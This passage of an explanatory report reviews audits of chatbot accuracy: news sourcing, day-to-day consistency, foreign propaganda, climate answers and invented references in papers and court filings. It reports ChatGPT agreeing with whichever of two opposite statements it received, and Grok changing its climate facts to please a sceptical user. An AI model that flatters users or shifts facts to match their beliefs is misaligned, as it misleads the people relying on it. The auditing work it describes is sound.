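Grok did best here, but in Tiller and colleagues' study it gave significantly more highly problematic answers than expected by chance. The studies tested different versions and used different measures, so neither provides a general ranking of chatbots.

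### News and current affairs

The largest audit of chatbots' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and their journalists graded the answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor or missing sourcing, at 31%, while 20% had significant accuracy problems.

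DigiBanglaTech's *AI Accuracy Alarms* (2025) reports that nearly half of the answers "contained false or misleading information". That overstates the finding, since a true statement with a missing or wrong source could also count as a significant problem. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because chatbots compete with them for audiences and use their reporting. This is no reason to dismiss the grades, but graders from outside the news industry could usefully check a sample.

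In an earlier BBC study, covered in The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 journalists graded answers to 100 questions in December 2024 and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The later study's 45% could be a small improvement, but that study covered more countries and languages and used more graders, so the two figures are not a reliable measure of change.

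Failure rates can be much higher on a different task. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The German broadcaster DW reports that the tools failed in 60% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok. Few people use chatbots this way, but the results are relevant to whether publishers get credit for their work.

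Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, ran a larger news audit in 2026 that put more than 3,100 questions to each of four chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure depends heavily on judgements about political balance, which are harder to settle than facts.

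Some of these judgements are well founded. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test that gave each chatbot two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, and Grok took the right-wing side both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. ChatGPT's answers are a clear case of sycophancy, which a grader who saw only one of them could have missed.

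Language also affects which sources a chatbot uses. Researchers at Stanford asked six chatbots about current stories from six regional BBC services, five of which do not publish in English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that nine of the ten most-cited websites were still mainly in English, with English Wikipedia cited most. The chatbots did worse on Hindi news, and the researchers note that English-language sources may give different figures from local ones.

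### Answers that change from one day to the next

Most auditors ask each question once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this benchmark, covers answers on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff graded the answers on five criteria, including consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

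Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model stopped making sense.

Daily testing can reveal errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one day in seven, a one-day audit has an 86% chance of missing the error. Over 70 days, an auditor would expect about ten wrong answers. It is harder for an outside auditor to find out why the answers vary. The model may produce different words by chance, the search may return different pages, or the company may have changed the product between tests.

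*Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 audit of advice for marathon runners, asked each question ten times. All ten of Gemini's answers to one question mentioned magnesium, but only five mentioned vitamin D, five mentioned bone density, and four mentioned calcium. Two runners asking the same question could therefore receive noticeably different advice, even if every answer was accurate.

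Full Fact's questions cover only 22 points, however often its staff ask them. In a separate analysis of more recent rumours, published in August 2026, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and supposed royal quarrels, both before and after the charity published fact checks. In a similar case, Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* explains how the charity matched the footage to a street near Glasgow Central Station.

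The errors that continued after publication show that putting a correction online does not guarantee that a chatbot will find and use it. Because the analysis selected false or fake content that was already circulating, it is better evidence that such failures occur than of how common they are.

### Foreign propaganda

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, released an audit of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that by one estimate published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Like the blog posts about bixonimania, the websites could influence chatbots' answers without human readers.

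In a wider audit that August, NewsGuard (2025) found a similar rate. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. However, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, by which time they had live web search.

In 2024, the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 questions and repeated the falsehood in 18, or 26% of their answers. A year later, they answered all 100 and repeated it in 35. Although the chatbots misled users more often, "twice as bad" would be a poor description of the change, because correct answers also rose, from 51 to 65, if all the remaining answers corrected the falsehood.

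In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, tested six popular chatbots with web access on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. For each narrative, they asked a neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the falsehood was true ("why did this happen?"). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise.

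An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met only some of these conditions was labelled "muddled" and also counted as a failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that the story lacked official confirmation, so a reader who stopped earlier would have been misinformed.

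The rates in the 2025 and 2026 audits are fairly close, at about 35% and 25%, although the coverage gives opposite impressions. Some of the difference may be real improvement, but the products and the wording of the prompts also changed. The 2026 test covered six chatbots popular in the United States, and the Pravda audit covered ten, including smaller services such as You.com. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company's regular audits also imitate propagandists who want a chatbot to write false content for them. The NPR test left such requests out, and a chatbot that corrects a curious user may still write a false article on request.

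Two other NewsGuard audits show how much the 2026 result depends on the chatbot and the language. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, a rate similar to that in the NPR test. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user without a correction, but it is less harmful than an endorsement. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that 11 AI tools repeated such falsehoods in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English.

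### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

NPR also ran the 30 questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. For this comparison, a chatbot failed only if it did nothing to challenge the falsehood, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines.

This standard favors search engines, because a page with nine misleading links and one accurate link would pass, even though the user might click on a misleading one. That makes the chatbots' better result more persuasive. But including Yandex, which American users rarely choose, may have raised the search engines' failure rate.

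AI summaries, the short answers above search results, did worse than both. Overall, they debunked most of the narratives but left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the search engines did. Google's summaries mostly succeeded and Bing's mostly failed, with DuckDuckGo's in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers. Summaries may do worse because they condense whatever ranks highly, while a chatbot can run more searches and compare what it finds, but this was not tested.

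In most cases, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Forum AI's audit found such citations in 35% of answers on foreign policy and counted them as a failing. Whether such a citation is a failing depends on how it is used. A Chinese state newspaper is a reasonable source for Beijing's official position, but an answer about a Taiwanese petition should not rely on it alone.

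Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others found that fact checks may greatly improve answers once they enter a model's training data. This may be why some errors continued after Full Fact published its corrections.

Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first point is correct, but the failures still matter because people are most likely to ask about a false story while it is spreading. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. An auditor who reused those questions would record an improvement even if Bing's other summaries were no better, so repeated audits need new questions.

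### Climate answers for users with different beliefs

Global Witness, which campaigns on climate and human rights, tested whether chatbots give different climate information to people with different beliefs. Its investigators introduced themselves to Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI as one of two invented users, and neither introduction mentioned climate. One user liked scientists and trusted mainstream media, while the other disliked scientists, doubted that Covid-19 was real and preferred online influencers.

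The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports that all three chatbots gave the first user reasonably reliable information. With the second user, Grok questioned whether there was a climate crisis and recommended known climate sceptics as "truth-tellers". It also said a UN agency had projected that net zero policies would cut the food supply by 15% by 2030. ChatGPT suggested some sceptics too, but it stated the scientific consensus first and included warnings about the sceptics. Meta AI gave both users much the same answers.

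Some of ChatGPT's changes were harmless, such as raising the question of who benefits from climate conferences. Adjusting emphasis to suit a reader's interests can be good communication if the facts stay the same, but Grok's factual claims changed. As in Perez and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a description of the user was apparently enough to change the answers, without any objection from the user.

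However, the evidence consists mainly of selected quotations, and a campaign group has a reason to choose the most striking ones. The published account does not report how many times the investigators repeated each conversation, so some differences could be chance. The investigators also did not include a user without stated beliefs for comparison. To support its finding that the UN projection was invented, *The Nerve* cites an online search that found no trace of it and a Google AI summary, which is weak evidence because it could contain the kind of errors the article reports. A stronger test would repeat each conversation many times and use graders who did not know which user had received which answer.

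### Why audits and benchmarks give different error rates

The best models in the climate test by UNESCO and University College London correctly answered around nine in ten textbook questions, while Tiller and colleagues' experts found fault with half of the health answers. These results are compatible because a benchmark usually has an answer key, so a correct fact earns full credit even if the answer omits a warning or cites a shop as a source. Auditors often mark an answer down for either. Audits also tend to select subjects where misinformation is common, and often test the free version of a chatbot, which may use a weaker model than the one a developer enters in a benchmark.

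Benchmarks and audits can also produce similar error rates. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the best models in Google's FACTS benchmark were wrong about a third of the time, close to the rate in NewsGuard's 2025 audits. The similarity is a coincidence, since the two tests have little in common except that their designers looked for difficult questions.

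News reports often present an audit's failure rate as the error rate for all answers. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) covers NewsGuard's August 2025 audit under the headline "1 in 3 AI answers are false". Every question in that audit concerned a false claim, so the one-in-three rate does not apply to requests for a recipe or the boiling point of water.

The audits described here cannot measure the error rate in ordinary use, because that rate depends on how often people ask each kind of question, which outsiders do not know. Suppose a chatbot gives problematic answers to 50% of difficult health questions and 3% of other health questions. If 2% of the health questions people ask are difficult, 3.9% of its answers are problematic. If 40% are difficult, 21.8% are problematic. An audit that asked only difficult questions would find a rate of 50% in both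 cases.

Audits that use patients' questions come closer to public use. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues of chatbots' answers to patients' requests for medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%. These rates are concerning, but they come from older models, and people also ask chatbots many health questions that are not requests for advice.

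To estimate the rate in ordinary use, independent experts would have to grade a random sample of real conversations, including the follow-up questions. The companies that hold those conversations would need a way to share them without exposing users' medical histories.

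## Invented references in research papers and court filings

Research papers and court filings also provide evidence of how people use chatbots outside tests. When a published paper cites a work that does not exist, the author, reviewers and editors all missed the error. The number of such references depends on how often models invent them, how many authors use models and how carefully people check, so it is not a model's error rate. But references are easier to check than most claims, because the checker only has to find out whether the cited work exists.

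### How to check a reference

A reference usually gives a title, authors, journal, year and page numbers. It often includes a DOI, a permanent identifier that should lead to the publisher's page. A checker follows the DOI, compares that page with the reference, and searches for the title in databases such as Google Scholar, Crossref and PubMed. If nothing matches, the checker can search for the authors and then look through the cited journal issue.

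Citing a work that does not exist leaves the claim without evidence, which is more serious than giving the wrong page number for a real work. Some cases fall in between. *Nature* (2026) describes a reference that listed a researcher named Cabanac as the author of an article in that journal. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, and the DOI did not lead to it.

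A failed database search also doesn't prove that a reference was invented. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of models' advice on orthodontics, reports a hallucination rate of 74.2%, which rises to 89.8% if references are counted as missing when the database query failed.

### What models write when asked for references

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025, about a year after the model's release, and asked for at least 20 references in each. Depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder each had one general review and one on digital treatments. The researchers counted a reference as real if an existing publication closely matched its title and authors.

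Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were invented. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45%) contained errors, most often in the DOI, and the other 77 were correct. A working link did not prove that a reference was real, because 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles.

The model invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the idea that models do worse on subjects with less written about them, although the singleton rate alone does not explain invented references. The model wrote each review only once, so the differences between disorders may be partly due to a few bad runs.

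The table compares these results with those of older and newer models. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, tested the first two. The ChatGPT-5 figures come from *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, and the last row is from *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026).

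| Model | Task | Invented | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Short reviews on 42 topics | 55% | – |
| GPT-4 | Short reviews on 42 topics | 18% | – |
| GPT-4o | Six mental health reviews | 20% | 44% |
| ChatGPT-5 | References for orthopaedic guidelines | 7% | 49% |
| Five models released in 2026, no web search | Biomedical references | 35% | 32% |

The tasks and definitions differ too much for the results to show a trend. ChatGPT-5's references had 840 wrong titles, but the graders classed only 195 references as invented, so they must have accepted hundreds of references with wrong titles as versions of real works. A stricter rule would have given a higher rate of invented references.

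Across all 26 models in the 2026 test, the rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined about half the requests.

Models invent far fewer references when they can choose from real records. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models picked references from a list of papers in the prompt, and at most 1.2% of their citations matched nothing on the list. Stricter citation requirements may not help. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found more invalid references in documents written under such requirements, though they studied only 36 documents.

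### Papers at computational linguistics conferences

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) looked for invented references in all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language and computing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. A program extracted 741,656 references and kept those that mentioned one of the field's conferences or arXiv, a preprint server. It then searched four databases for each title and flagged the reference as possibly invented if it found no title at least 90% similar. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these papers by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each.

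Researchers found 295 conference papers with at least one invented reference. The number rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they examined, had 154 (3.7%).

The hand check found no invented references in 90% of the papers with a candidate, often because the program had misread the PDF. It confirmed a case in only 5% of papers with a single candidate, compared with 77% of those with four or more. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in survey papers about language models were fabricated, but the figure fell to about 0.14% after a new audit using the reference lists in the papers' source files.

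Sakai and colleagues' total could still be too low, because they did not check references to most other journals and conferences. It could also be too high, since they counted a reference as invented if a similar paper existed but at least two main details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source. Linardon and colleagues might have classed some of those as real references with errors.

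An untraceable reference also does not prove that a model wrote it. *GhostCite* (2026) found one in a paper from a 2022 security conference, held before ChatGPT's release. But a handful of older cases cannot explain a rise from 20 papers to 275.

### Counts in other fields

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all its references. He says in an interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), that a journal editor then questioned one of them, which the chatbot had invented. He later led an audit of 2,471,758 biomedical papers, and *The Lancet* published the audit in May 2026.

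CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were invented, and that these appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference. In 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. The detection system had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of its findings may be a false alarm.

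In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the total number of invented references without judging each one individually. They searched for 111 million references from four large archives and measured the share with no matching title. Misprints and obscure sources had always left some references unmatched, so the researchers subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (the archive that Topaz's team used) and 1.91% on SSRN (a server for social science and law). Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

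The two studies give very different estimates for PubMed Central. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled there had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the *Lancet* audit's figure of 51 per 10,000 at the end of 2025. The audit skipped some 28 million references without a usable identifier, and invented works may be concentrated among them. According to Practical Neurology, the audit team also measured how many of its findings were right but not how many cases it missed. Zhao and colleagues, in contrast, may have overcounted, since anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024.

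Language models are the most likely main cause of invented references. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of them in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. But this is a correlation, and Topaz's team also mentions other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

Smaller fields show a similar pattern. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed invented references at the main American conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

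In November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a digest from a site that tracks retractions, suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". These counts can't confirm or refute that, because the most recent data are from early 2026 and biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. New cases would keep appearing for months even if every model stopped inventing references today.

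### Court filings

Chatbots also invent the court decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where a party relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025, with about 90% from that year. By April 2026 the total was above 1,300, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. Vaquill, a legal technology company, reports 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

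The database therefore grew by about 150 cases a month in 2026, with no clear acceleration. Nobody knows what share of filings this represents. Charlotin explains, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database covers court decisions and not the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. A citation that nobody checked, or that a lawyer quietly corrected, would not appear. The increase could also partly reflect judges and opponents checking more often.

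Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, examined a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers and found that most came from solo practices or small firms. Specialised software does not remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### How false references could feed on themselves

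An invented reference in a published paper may mislead later authors and models into citing it, which makes it look more established. Researchers have observed some steps in this cycle, but not all.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Models invent references | Observed in experiments |
| Invented references reach published papers | Observed, though the role of a model is usually inferred |
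| Databases list the invented works | Observed |
| Other authors cite them | Observed in some cases |
| Models retrieve them and cite them again | Inferred |
| Models learn them in training and repeat them | Inferred |

Editorial checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

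Google Scholar builds entries partly from other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can get its own entry. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for a supposed 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two papers cite. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the *Lancet* audit, reports that some invented references already appear in other articles and in systematic reviews. Later authors may have copied these references, but a model could also have generated the same invented reference for two authors separately.

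Such entries make checks for invented references less reliable. Zhao and colleagues treated a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented work that enough papers had cited would pass.

Invented references seem more likely to get back into models through retrieval than through training. A model that chooses from database records rarely invents a reference, but it has no protection against a record that is already false. A medical journal published a paper citing the bixonimania preprints and later retracted it, which suggests how easily this could happen. A model seems less likely to learn any single invented reference in training, because models are bad at recalling titles that appear in only one or two papers. Nobody has yet traced a particular invented reference from a paper through a model and into a new paper.

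### What journals, conferences and courts do

Conferences have begun to check papers for invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL 2026 checked the final versions of its accepted papers and found that more than 100 cited non-existent works. The organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review, and arXiv plans to ban researchers who submit them.

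Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties because an author may have copied a false entry from a database in good faith. That is a fair objection when one reference in forty is bad, although the author has still cited a paper without opening it. This seems to be common, as Tay mentions a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that a case should be treated as misconduct when the citations serve as the paper's data.

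Journals have been slow to correct papers with invented references. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. One pharmacy journal published a paper citing a non-existent *Nature* article attributed to a co-founder of Retraction Watch, and had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

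Courts can act faster because the opposing side has a reason to check citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. The UNC Law Library also notes that one American court changed its rules so that anyone filing must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

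Automatic checking would cost less than any of this if it were reliable. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 71 correct and 33 invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
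| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the correct ones. In a paper with 40 references, one of them invented, it would probably catch the invented one and flag about 20 others. The test covered only three documents, and HalRef was built for computational linguistics papers, which may explain some of its false alarms. The *Lancet* team reached a precision of 91% by adding several filters, but missed an unknown number of cases as a result.

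For now, the tools are useful for producing a list for a person to check. An author can check the list for one paper in minutes, but a conference with thousands of papers would need many volunteers. Even a perfect tool of this kind would accept a real paper that does not support the claim it is cited for.
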